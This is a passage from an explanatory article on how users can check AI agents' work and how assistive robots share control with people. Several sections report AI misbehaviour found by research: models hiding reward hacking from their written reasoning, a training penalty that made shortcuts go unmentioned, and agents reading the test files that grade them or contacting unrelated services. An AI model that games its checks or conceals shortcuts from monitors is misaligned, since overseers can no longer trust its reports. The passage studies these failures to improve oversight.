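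The second Magentic-UI study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available.

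Participants looked at finished answers and judged whether each was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm.

| Display | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements when the agent was right | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display was tested with a different set of three questions, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Participants' comments suggest that the display mattered too. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that its steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Others accepted a wrong answer because they could see supporting evidence.

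A flowchart of the traveller's rebooking would have the same problem. It might show the agent opening the booking, choosing a flight and paying, and it would look the same if the agent had picked the wrong Thursday. A specification would include the line "the flight leaves on Thursday 12 March", which the traveller can compare with the date on the ticket.

The specification took longest to use, and some participants felt lost without the order of events. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

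### Faster checking without more errors caught

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attached the specification to the full trace. Users could select a requirement or an assumption to go to the matching step and its highlighted screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if met, a yellow question mark if unknown or a red cross if contradicted.

Each participant judged four finished answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely.

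The researchers reported differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the typical spread of the scores:

g = J × (average with new interface − average with old interface) / standard deviation

J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. The researchers treated a g of about 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, and the sign shows the direction of the difference. For example, participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The 41-second gap is about two-thirds of the standard deviation, which is roughly 62 seconds, and g is −0.65 after the correction.

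| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence out of 7, when participants missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

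Three of the four intervals include zero, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero. With 12 participants, none of these estimates is precise.

The published percentages and averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old interface. But the new interface left people more confident about the 11 wrong answers they missed.

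The green ticks may explain why. The researchers placed them according to the agent's own trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the user still saw a tick. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident" because of the check mark. Another accepted a wrong answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

Many participants also redid part of the task in the browser, which may have narrowed the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several said they would not do this in everyday life, so real users may miss more.

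The agent in the third study ran on GPT-5, and agents in late 2026 should make fewer mistakes. People will still need to review their work, because participants changed their minds as they worked and disagreed about what was good enough. One participant was happy with the result even after noticing that the agent had found only five of six recipes.

### Whether an explanation can be believed

A tick, summary or explanation based on the agent's own account is only as reliable as that account. A designer might try to solve this by having a second model write the explanations. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) audited such a system in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*. Their agent tracked electricity demand in Germany and raised or lowered generation, and a language model explained each action to the operator in one sentence.

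The researchers picked cases in which the agent had moved generation the wrong way although its own planner rated the opposite direction as better. Three language models each explained 20 of these cases. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The numbers in the explanations were accurate, but the models described bad decisions as cautious or as a way of smoothing demand.

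Raval and colleagues asked in their prompt why the agent had chosen the action. That question assumes there was a good reason, so they treat the rates as upper bounds. It would be fairer to ask whether the action was justified, but they have not tested that. They also used older models, and their records do not show how they selected the cases.

In another test, they added 600 megawatts to the agent's demand readings for ten steps, which shifted its estimate by up to 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations flagged anything odd. The shift was about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, which may have been too small for any reasonable check to catch. The explainers had also received the corrupted estimate as fact, and an explainer that sees only the agent's data can repeat the agent's mistake.

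Nobody showed these explanations to human operators, so the audit did not measure how many people they would have fooled. Some Magentic-UI participants accepted a wrong answer because the process sounded reasonable, which suggests that the explanations would have fooled some people.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may leave out part of the real process. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Such a model may learn to reward hack, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend, and its written reasoning may not mention this.

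Researchers trained a model to admit when a hint in a question had influenced its answer. The hints pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following new kinds of hint. After this, only 6% of its answers were reward hacks that it did not mention. Training can therefore make written reasoning more honest, at least about hints of this sort.

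### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Anca Dragan, who led the legibility experiments with robots, co-wrote the post.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

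As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts early in training, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts rose as much as the associated features did, it would take 126 by the end, about 46 of them silently. Someone who monitored only the wording would think the problem was shrinking.

The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning text caused the change.

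Both here and in Dragan and Srinivasa's work, optimisation pushed a measure past the point where it was reliable. When their planner exaggerated a movement too far, its legibility score kept rising after people had begun to doubt that the dot was heading for either goal. Google's penalty used reasoning that didn't mention shortcuts as a proxy for a solution that didn't take them, and training weakened the link between the two.

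The analogy has an important limit. The exaggerated movement at least looked odd to the people watching it, but a reader of the model's cleaned-up reasoning gets no such warning, because reasoning that leaves out a shortcut looks just like reasoning from a model that took none. The remedies also differ. Dragan and Srinivasa could cap the exaggeration and keep most of its benefit, whereas Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning at all.

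### What actions reveal without an explanation

If an agent's words are unreliable, an observer might rely on its actions alone. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2026) measured how much an observer can infer about an agent this way. A small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, played 36 characters in a grid world, each with one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems. The belief systems came from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which classifies characters as good, neutral or evil and as lawful, neutral or chaotic.

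Starace and Soule then trained other models to identify the character from its recorded behaviour. These models identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For belief systems, the best result was 34%, compared with 11% for guessing. A character that wants wealth keeps collecting it, but a character that helps a stranger may be kind, expect a favour in return or be building an alliance.

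The exact figures come from one small model playing roles in one artificial world, and accuracy fell when other models played the characters. But agents in other settings can also take the same action for different reasons. Two agents might both book the traveller a 7.40 flight, one because it arrives before the meeting and the other because it was at the top of the page. Their clicks would be the same, but on the next trip the second agent could book a flight that arrives too late.

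The actions shown to the user also have to come from a reliable record. An agent's own log treats each command as one step, even if the command starts a program that does hundreds of things. AgentSpy, built by Bühler and colleagues, runs an agent in an isolated environment and records from outside it which programs start, which files they open and which internet hosts they contact. In one task, the agent had to find fake references in a bibliography. A single step in its log involved 35 connections to Crossref, a database of publications, to look up seven titles.

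Bühler and colleagues ran three recent models on 77 tasks, three times each, and examined the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task. In 8 cases the agent contacted irrelevant online services, in 6 it read the test files that would grade its work, and in 5 it explored its surroundings, with some overlap. A user who saw only the correct result would not have known about any of this activity.

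An independent record shows what an agent did, but often not why. When the two researchers who reviewed the records could not tell what an agent was trying to do, they went back to the agent's own log. A system-level record would also do little to reveal that the agent had booked the wrong Thursday, because the agent contacts the same airline website whichever date it books. The airline's own booking is the independent record that would show that mistake.

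### The case for showing reasoning

Written reasoning can reveal intentions that a record of actions does not. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports a test in which GPT-4o looked for reward hacking by an advanced reasoning model during its training on coding tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it could see only the actions and outputs. The reasoning often openly stated a plan to subvert the task.

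This is compatible with the findings on unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning that describes a shortcut is strong evidence that the agent is considering one, but the lack of such a description is only weak evidence that it isn't, and weaker still if training has put optimization pressure on the reasoning text. Even at the start of Google's run, the reasoning left out about one shortcut in nine.

Some models can also control what their reasoning contains. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any model current in October 2026, and that the test did not exist when Google released the model. Some providers encrypt the reasoning, so the user's software cannot read it.

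Unlike GPT-4o, the Magentic-UI participants also could not read every line without getting bored. It therefore makes sense to keep written reasoning available to automated monitors and to users who want to investigate something, but not to make it the main thing a user sees. A long, thoughtful account can easily reassure people who haven't checked anything.

### Choosing what to show

The studies suggest the following procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

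1. **List the mistakes that would matter.** For the traveller, these include the wrong date, a fare above their limit and a hotel cancelled by accident. A display designed around the agent's steps may not reveal any of them.
2. **Find where each mistake would be visible, and when.** The wrong date is visible on the payment page, while the traveller can still correct it. An accidental cancellation may be visible only in the hotel's records.
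3. **Take the facts from outside the agent's account where possible.** The airline's confirmation is better evidence of the date than the agent's sentence about it. For work on a computer, a record like AgentSpy's can do the same job.
4. **Put the outcome first.** Show what the user asked for beside what the agent did, followed by the assumptions with the largest consequences. Mark anything the agent could not find as not found, so that an estimate doesn't look like a fact. Let the user change a requirement or an assumption, because they may have changed their mind.
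5. **Link each item to its evidence, and keep the rest one click away.** Users who want the order of events can open the log or the reasoning. If the agent changes its plan, show the difference from the old one.
6. **Give users some runs with known errors and count how many they catch.** Asking which display they prefer is not a substitute.

The clearest sign that a display is more persuasive than informative is that users become more confident without catching more errors, as they did in the third Magentic-UI study. If users say they accepted a wrong answer because of its sensible steps or the amount of evidence, they probably judged the presentation rather than the answer.

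A designer can also compare what the agent displays in successful and failed runs. Suppose a user thinks an agent has a 70% chance of being right, and a full row of green ticks appears in 95% of successful runs and 90% of failed ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the ticks should raise the user's estimate only to 71%. If the ticks appeared in just 30% of failed runs, the estimate should rise to 88%. The ticks would look the same to the user in both cases, so the designer has to measure how often they appear when the agent is wrong.

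## How robots combine a person's control with their own

A person may see exactly what a machine is about to do and still want it to do something else. When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the two can disagree many times a second, and the arm can't stop each time to resolve the disagreement. It needs an arbitration rule that combines the two commands into one movement. The most common rule averages them, but this can cause a collision that both the person and the robot were steering to avoid. Software agents need an alternative to averaging even more than robot arms do.

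### Policy blending

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, gave this averaging a general form called policy blending. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every situation. The robot predicts which object the person wants, and its policy is its own way of reaching that object. The arm then carries out a mixture:

executed action = (1 − α) × user's input + α × robot's action

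The weight α runs from 0, where the person steers without help (teleoperation), to 1, where the robot acts alone. Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α rise with the robot's confidence about the person's goal. The robot infers that goal from the person's input, much as an onlooker infers an arm's goal from its path.

A simple measure of confidence uses the distance d between the hand and the object that the robot has predicted:

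confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

D is the distance beyond which the robot's confidence is zero. Suppose D is 50 centimetres and α equals the confidence. When the hand is 30 centimetres away, α is 0.4. If the person's input would move the hand 10 centimetres to the left and the robot's policy would move it 5, the hand moves 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 centimetres. At a distance of 10 centimetres, α is 0.8 and the same two commands move the hand 6 centimetres.

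This measure depends only on how close the hand is to an object, not on whether the person wants it. A hand that passes the wrong cup on its way to the right one can make the robot more confident about the wrong cup.

### Timid and aggressive assistance

Dragan and Srinivasa's *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012) describes an experiment on how quickly a robot should take over from the person controlling it. Eight students guided the robot HERB by moving their bodies while a sensor tracked them. They had to make HERB grasp the farther of two objects on a table.

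Each student used a timid and an aggressive mode of assistance. In the timid mode, α rose with the robot's confidence but levelled off before the robot could take full control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took control as soon as its confidence passed a minimum. The researchers also made the reach easy or hard by moving the target, and varied whether the robot's policy headed for the right object. In the "wrong" tasks, the policy headed for whichever object was closest to the student's current position, and at first that object was not the target.

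| | Robot had the right object | Robot had the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy reach** | Both modes took about the same time, and preferences were split | Timid mode was faster, and students preferred it |
| **Hard reach** | Aggressive mode was faster for every student, and all of them preferred it | Timid mode was faster, and students preferred it |

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Students needed 30.1 seconds longer when the robot had the wrong object, and 19.4 seconds longer in the aggressive mode than in the timid one. The difference between modes depends heavily on the study's design, because the robot had the wrong object in half of the tasks. The aggressive mode would look better with a robot that made fewer mistakes.

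One earlier study found aggressive assistance better, while another found that users preferred manual control. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute this apparent contradiction to how hard the tasks were. When a reach is easy, correct assistance saves little time, and some students preferred the timid mode, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

Students also said that, after seeing the robot make a mistake, they did not trust the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was right this time. A robot that takes over therefore needs legible motion more than one that only nudges does. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that α should depend on context, including the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even who the user is.

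### When the average hits the obstacle

Changing α does not solve every problem with blending. Suppose an obstacle stands directly ahead of a powered wheelchair. The user steers right (+1) and the controller steers left (−1). Either command alone would avoid the obstacle. With equal weights, the blended command is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the wheelchair drives straight into the obstacle.

Other weights often fail too. If the obstacle blocks every direction between −0.7 and +0.7, the blend is safe only when α is below 0.15 or above 0.85. The user gets almost no help below 0.15, but above 0.85 the controller overrides a safe choice. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) traces this dilemma to the controller settling on one best path before it considers what the user wants.

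Trautman's alternative keeps several safe paths open and asks which of them agrees best with the user. In a simplified version, each path's score is the controller's own weight for the path multiplied by its agreement with the user:

agreement = exp(−(user's direction − path's direction)² / 2γ)

A smaller γ makes the controller follow the user's input more closely. Say γ is 1 and the controller slightly favours going left, with a weight of 0.6 against 0.4 for going right. If the user steers right, the right-hand path scores 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 and the left-hand path scores 0.6 × 0.135 = 0.08, so the wheelchair goes right. If the user steers straight at the obstacle, both paths agree with that input equally well, so the wheelchair goes left because that path has the higher weight. The path through the middle is not an option because it is unsafe.

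Under this approach, averaging is the best rule only when the user and the controller each have a single cluster of likely paths. Trautman proves that it is generally not the best when either has more than one. Systems that use a person's input to predict their goal and then average the robot's action with that same input are also open to a statistical objection, because they count the input twice. Trautman sees no sound way to correct the weights afterwards.

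Trautman's paper contains no experiments, but others have since applied the approach to wheelchair navigation, according to *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025). Newer systems can also take the user's command into account before the robot has chosen a movement. *Assistron* (2026) uses a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model refines a movement over several passes, and Assistron steers those passes towards the user's command without retraining the model.

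### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending has another weakness: a robot that waits for a confident prediction gives no help until it has one. On a crowded table, that may come only when the person has nearly finished. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, developed a method that doesn't choose a goal at all. It keeps a probability for every goal and picks the action with the lowest expected remaining cost:

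expected cost of an action = Σ P(goal) × remaining cost of the action if that is the goal

In this example, a hand is at (0, 0), with one cup ahead to the left at (−1, 4) and another ahead to the right at (1, 4). The hand moves one unit per second, and the aim is to minimize the time needed to reach the cup the person wants. The table shows how many seconds would remain after each possible move.

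| Move during the next second | Time left if the person wants the left cup | Time left if the person wants the right cup | Expected time, both equally likely | Expected time, right cup 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| Straight ahead | 3.16 | 3.16 | **3.16** | 3.16 |
| Towards the left cup | 3.12 | 3.27 | 3.20 | 3.26 |
| Towards the right cup | 3.27 | 3.12 | 3.20 | **3.14** |

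When the person is equally likely to want either cup, the best move is straight ahead, which saves almost a full second whichever cup they want. Going straight ahead remains the best of these four moves until one cup is about 74% likely. When the right cup is 90% likely, the hand should turn towards it.

The benefit disappears when the goals lie in opposite directions. If the hand is at (0, 4), midway between the cups, moving towards one cup means moving away from the other. Javdani and colleagues show that the robot here gives no help at first, then helps more as its confidence grows, so their method behaves much like blending.

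The full method also penalizes the robot for departing from the user's command, so a large departure has to reduce the remaining cost by enough to outweigh the penalty. The method updates the goal probabilities from the user's input alone. Otherwise, the robot could drift towards a cup, take its own drift as evidence that the user wanted that cup, and grow steadily more confident in its guess.

### The premise of hindsight optimisation

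An ideal planner would consider everything it might learn later, including how the person might respond to each of its moves, but that calculation is generally intractable. Hindsight optimisation simplifies it by assuming that the planner will know the goal for certain at the next step. The planner can then work out the remaining cost for each goal separately, as in the table, and average the results.

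This assumption is false, but it does little harm when the person is using a joystick. The person keeps sending input, so the robot gets new information without seeking it, and the calculation is fast enough to repeat after each input. The method never acts just to find out what the person wants, because it assumes this will soon be clear. Javdani and colleagues count this as an advantage, since people would probably be frustrated if the robot kept prompting them for information.

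The method also assumes that people steer as they would without help, but Aronson and Short (2024) found that people deliberately change their input in response to assistance.

### The grasping and feeding experiments

Javdani and colleagues compared their expected-cost method with blending in a study of ten people, all with experience in robotics. Participants used two joysticks to move a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup, and grasped each object once with each method. Half began with blending and half with the expected-cost method.

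People grasped the objects significantly faster (p = 0.006) and with less joystick input (p = 0.021) when they used the expected-cost method. They noticed the difference in speed, but they didn't like the method more. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.9 out of 7 on average and the expected-cost method 4.1. When asked to compare the two on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the expected-cost method), with 4 meaning no preference, they averaged 2.9. With only ten participants, neither the difference in ratings nor the preference for blending was statistically significant. One participant said they worked a little faster with the new method but disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own".

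The recorded movements help explain the split in preferences. Some people who liked the expected-cost method let the robot do most of the moving and used the joysticks only to correct it. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. Their resistance may have been reasonable, because the cost function included only distance to the object, and the robot did not always reach for the cup as they would have. Even so, a participant who resisted the assistance finished faster with it.

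*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) extended the work to a feeding task with 23 participants. Assistance that first had to predict the goal took 29.4 seconds on average to start and was active only 31% of the time, so people steered by themselves for most of the task. This time, participants preferred the expected-cost method.

The preference may have changed because feeding was the harder task, so people had more to gain from giving up some control. This would fit the results for the timid and aggressive modes, where students valued strong assistance on hard reaches but disagreed about it on easy ones. Nobody has tested this explanation for the two studies. The preference for blending in the grasping study was also uncertain, so the reversal may have been smaller than the averages suggest.

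### Efficiency against control

More recent studies have found the same conflict between finishing quickly and feeling in charge. *SAPS* (2026) combined a user's commands with those of a pretrained robot policy. An expert user with quadriplegia performed as well or better with this assistance than with plain teleoperation, but preferred plain teleoperation and reported a lower workload with it on the real robot. In *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), people navigated a telepresence robot either by sharing control continuously or by switching between manual and automatic control. The two methods did not differ significantly in efficiency or effort. Some users chose switching because they felt more in control, and others chose sharing because it took them less effort.

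How much assistance helps people depends on what they can do without it. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) reports tests of a robot that people control with electrical signals from their muscles. Shared autonomy saved the most time when the robot had to travel through several rooms and line up with distant objects. When the user had a close view of the task and continuous camera images, manual control was sometimes just as efficient. Shared autonomy also made the times much more consistent across attempts.

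Some complaints about losing control may be complaints about not knowing what the robot is doing. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people put objects on shelves and sorted them using several interfaces. In each task, 88% preferred assistance with visual or auditory feedback. The rest preferred either plain teleoperation (4% for shelving, 8% for sorting) or assistance without feedback (8% for shelving, 4% for sorting).

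*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The researchers added signals that showed the operator what the robot intended to do, and people completed the task significantly faster than with ordinary shared autonomy. In interviews afterwards, ten people preferred the version with these signals, and the two alternatives were each preferred by one person. When users say they want more control, designers should therefore try showing them more of the robot's intent before reducing its assistance.

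### Steering the user towards a better goal

Javdani and colleagues assume that the person has chosen the right goal and only needs help reaching it. But someone might choose a worse goal, such as grasping a bottle where it is likely to slip or stacking a heavy box on a fragile one. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues designed a robot that sometimes steers the person towards a goal it rates more highly.

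The robot estimates each person's adaptability, a number from 0 to 1 for how willing they are to adopt the robot's goal. In the model, a person can switch only if they recognise what the robot is aiming for:

P(person switches) = adaptability × P(person recognises the robot's goal)

A person with an adaptability of 0.75 and an 80% chance of recognising the goal has a 60% chance of switching. If the person keeps pushing the other way, the robot lowers its estimate of their adaptability and eventually complies.

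A penalty for disagreeing with the person gives the robot a reason to comply. The better goal was worth 11 points and the other goal 10, and the robot lost up to 0.32 points for each step of open disagreement. Four steps at the maximum penalty would therefore outweigh the 1 point the robot could gain by choosing the better goal. Without the penalty, the robot would ignore the joystick, because only its own actions move the arm.

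The researchers tested the method with 51 people, who used a joystick to direct a robot arm that was clearing two bottles from a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted to move first, and the researchers then made the other bottle the better goal for the robot. The robot always went for that bottle in one group, followed the person's choice in another, and adapted as described above in the third. Everyone did the task three times.

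With the adaptive robot, 12 of 16 people switched to the robot's bottle at least once, and 9 did so on the final attempt. When the robot followed the person's preference, only 2 of 17 people changed goals. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the robot that always insisted. They trusted it about as much as the robot that followed their preference, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

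The experiment can't show that people ended up better off when the robot resisted their choice. The researchers had labelled whichever bottle the person rejected as the better one, so the higher score shows that people gave way, not that they had been wrong. If the robot can correctly predict that one bottle will slip, a few seconds of resistance seem reasonable, since anyone who insists still gets their way. But the robot never gave people a reason for resisting.

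Another problem with the idea of adaptability is that the robot detects only that the person has stopped pushing. Someone who is too tired to resist therefore looks as adaptable as someone who agrees with the robot. This matters most for people with little strength or poor motor control, whom assistive arms are meant to serve. The researchers had also warned participants in two of the groups that the robot might not follow their inputs, which may have made resistance feel pointless.

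A software agent could avoid part of this objection by explaining itself in words. If the traveller asks for a flight that lands after the meeting starts, the agent can point out the clash and suggest an earlier flight. It should not treat silence as agreement, since the traveller may not have seen the message.

### What carries over to software agents

A person's choice and an agent's can't be averaged when the action is all-or-nothing, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Even when a middle option exists, it can be the worst one. The traveller might want the early flight, which arrives before the meeting, while the agent favours the late flight, which is the cheapest. A midday flight might miss the meeting and cost more than the late one, just as the average path hit the obstacle that the person and the robot would each have avoided.

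When actions are discrete, a system needs a rule about who decides. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) provides a formal framework in which a machine can carry out an action, advise it, request authorisation for it or do nothing. The person can act directly, evaluate a proposal, ask for advice or stay passive. A proposal's outcome depends on these choices, how much authority each side has and how much attention the person is paying. The same suggestion might prompt a decision from an attentive user but trigger a fallback if the user is distracted.

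In this framework, the designer decides how to evaluate each proposal, including which actions need approval. The framework shows how arbitration can work without blending, but it is not evidence that any particular division of authority works well with people.

Javdani and colleagues describe an older model by Fern and Tadepalli that also doesn't use blending. The assistant suggests actions, and the user accepts or rejects them. Even in this simple setting, finding the best suggestion is computationally very hard, but there is a limit to how far a greedy assistant, which picks what looks best at each moment, can fall short of the best.

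Choosing steps that serve several goals carries over better to software agents, though only as an analogy, since none of these experiments used one. An agent that doesn't know whether the traveller wants the morning or the afternoon flight can still log in, look up the change fee and check which seats are free, much as a robot can move straight ahead between two cups. Like the steps that reveal an agent's goal, these steps should be easy to undo. Paying to hold a seat on both flights would prepare for either choice but spend the traveller's money on a flight they may not want.

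This advice, to begin with the steps that all the likely goals share, applies when the user knows the goal and the agent doesn't. When only the agent knows the goal, it should follow the earlier lesson about legible behaviour and start with the steps that distinguish that goal from others.

Eventually the shared steps run out, and the premise of hindsight optimisation fails. Suppose the two flights are equally likely and booking the wrong one would cost $90 to fix. Booking either now has an expected cost of $45. Waiting a minute appears to lose only that minute, because the method assumes that the agent will know the right flight by then. Asking the traveller would take the same minute and interrupt their lunch, so the agent calculates that it should wait in silence. A minute later, it reaches the same result. A joystick would have supplied the missing information within a second, but the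 traveller has typed one sentence and left, so the agent has to ask.

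## Working out what the user wants and when to ask

A robot arm infers a person's goal from their joystick inputs. This inference can fail if the goal is not on the robot's list of possible goals, if the robot treats its own actions as evidence of the person's goal, or if the person steers differently when the robot helps. Software agents can fail in similar ways. They must also decide when to ask the user what they want, because the user may send nothing after the first request.

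### From inputs to a probable goal

After each input, the robot updates its estimate with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | inputs so far) ∝ P(latest input | goal) × P(goal | earlier inputs)

A common model assumes that people usually steer efficiently but make some mistakes:

P(input | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the input for that goal)

A β of 0 represents someone who steers at random, and a very large β represents someone who steers perfectly.

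Suppose a robot initially treats two cups as equally likely goals, and a person who wants the right-hand cup is twice as likely to push right as someone who wants the left-hand cup. One push to the right raises the right-hand cup's probability to 67%, three raise it to 89%, and ten raise it to 99.9%. If the person changes their mind after ten pushes, they need ten pushes to the left to return to even odds. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, call this runaway goal confidence. The longer someone has pursued one goal, the more effort they need before the robot infers that they now want another.

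Their remedy is to let old evidence fade. At each step, the robot multiplies the logarithm of the old odds by a number k between 0 and 1 before adding the new evidence. If k is 0.8, ten pushes to the right give the right-hand cup a probability of 96%, and three pushes to the left then make the left-hand cup more likely. Aronson and Short left user tests of this change to future work. A software agent with a long memory might need something similar, since a traveller who always chose the cheapest flight may stop doing so once an employer pays.

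### When the goal is not on the list

The probabilities of the listed goals add up to one, so one of them can look certain even if none fits. Say the person is steering towards a sink that the robot doesn't know about. Their input might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 if they wanted the left-hand cup and 1 in 100,000 if they wanted the right-hand one. Both goals explain the input badly, but if they started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives the left-hand cup a probability of 99%.

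Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, measure how well each goal explains the input before comparing it with the others. Leaving out a small correction, their measure is

confidence in a goal = (time steps × dimensions of movement) / (2 × wasted effort)

Wasted effort is how much more effort the person's path takes than the best path to that goal. The robot then blends its action with the person's, and the person's share of control is 1/confidence, capped at 1. If the person has wasted 5 units of effort over 20 steps in three dimensions, the confidence is 60/10, or 6, and the person keeps one-sixth of the control. If they have wasted 60 units, the confidence is 0.5 and they have full control.

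When confidence is low for every goal on the robot's list, Zurek and colleagues have it ask the person to demonstrate the missing goal. The robot learns a cost function from the demonstrations and adds the new goal to the list.

They tested this with 11 people, most with a technical background, who used a keyboard to steer a simulated arm. In one task, the goal was on the arm's list of possible goals. The other two tasks were reaching a location that was not on the list and pouring from a cup, a skill the arm lacked. The researchers compared the new method with ordinary blending and with no assistance.

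When the goal was on the arm's list, both kinds of assistance worked about equally well. When it wasn't, ordinary blending pulled people towards a listed goal, and they made significantly larger errors and pressed more keys than with the new method. Before any demonstrations, the new method performed about as well as no assistance, because control had returned to the user. After five demonstrations of each of the two new tasks, it reduced people's effort on both but did not make them more accurate at reaching the unlisted location.

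The method can't easily distinguish very poor steering from a goal that isn't on its list, so someone with a severe tremor might lose the robot's help when reaching for a cup that is on the list.

A software agent can also receive a request it did not anticipate. Suppose a traveller writes "sort out my Tuesday flight" and attaches a colleague's passport details. The agent considers changing the ticket and cancelling it, and finds a change much more probable. But neither explains the passport details, which are there because the traveller wants the colleague to take the trip. A language model can think of new interpretations, so its list is less rigid than the robot's, but it can still settle on one too early. By analogy with the robot, it should check whether its best interpretation explains the whole request and allow for the possibility that the user wants something else.

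### When the machine mistakes its own actions for evidence

When a robot helps move the arm, the arm's position partly reflects the robot's guess, so it is poor evidence of what the person wants.

For example, a hand starts at (0, 0), with cups at (−1, 4) and (1, 4). The robot moves it towards the right-hand cup while the person does nothing. If the robot infers the goal from the hand's position, its estimate of the probability that the person wants that cup rises from 50% to 54% after one unit of movement, then to 60%, 71% and 86% after the next three, even though the person has provided no evidence.

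If the robot bases its estimate only on the person's inputs, as in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, the estimate stays at 50% until the person touches the joystick.

A software agent could make the same mistake with an accepted draft. Suppose it writes a formal email, and the user sends it unchanged because they are in a hurry. If the agent records a preference for formal emails, its next draft will be formal too, and if the user accepts that one, the preference will seem confirmed. By analogy, the agent should learn from what the user writes, what they edit and what they choose when given real alternatives, and give little weight to an accepted default.

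*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot system that stores settled answers as standing preferences so that it doesn't ask the same question twice. This is reasonable when the user did answer the question. Recording where each preference came from would separate these answers from defaults that nobody objected to.

### When people adapt to the assistance

Learning only from the person's inputs does not solve everything, because people change their inputs when they get help. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) showed this in two experiments.

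In the first, 24 people moved a very fast ball around a screen to pop bubbles. They played once with direct control, once with the ball following an equal mix of their input and the computer's, and once with the computer fully controlling the ball and using their key presses only to estimate which bubble they wanted.

People popped more bubbles as the assistance increased, and they played differently. With direct control, 16 people described specific tactics such as moving along diagonals. With mixed control, 10 said they steered in a general direction and left the details to the computer. With the computer in full control, 10 described pressing keys more or less at random, and one said they "devolved to mashing the arrow keys". The computer still treated those key presses as evidence of a goal. The recorded inputs matched these accounts, since people made fewer changes of direction as assistance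 increased.

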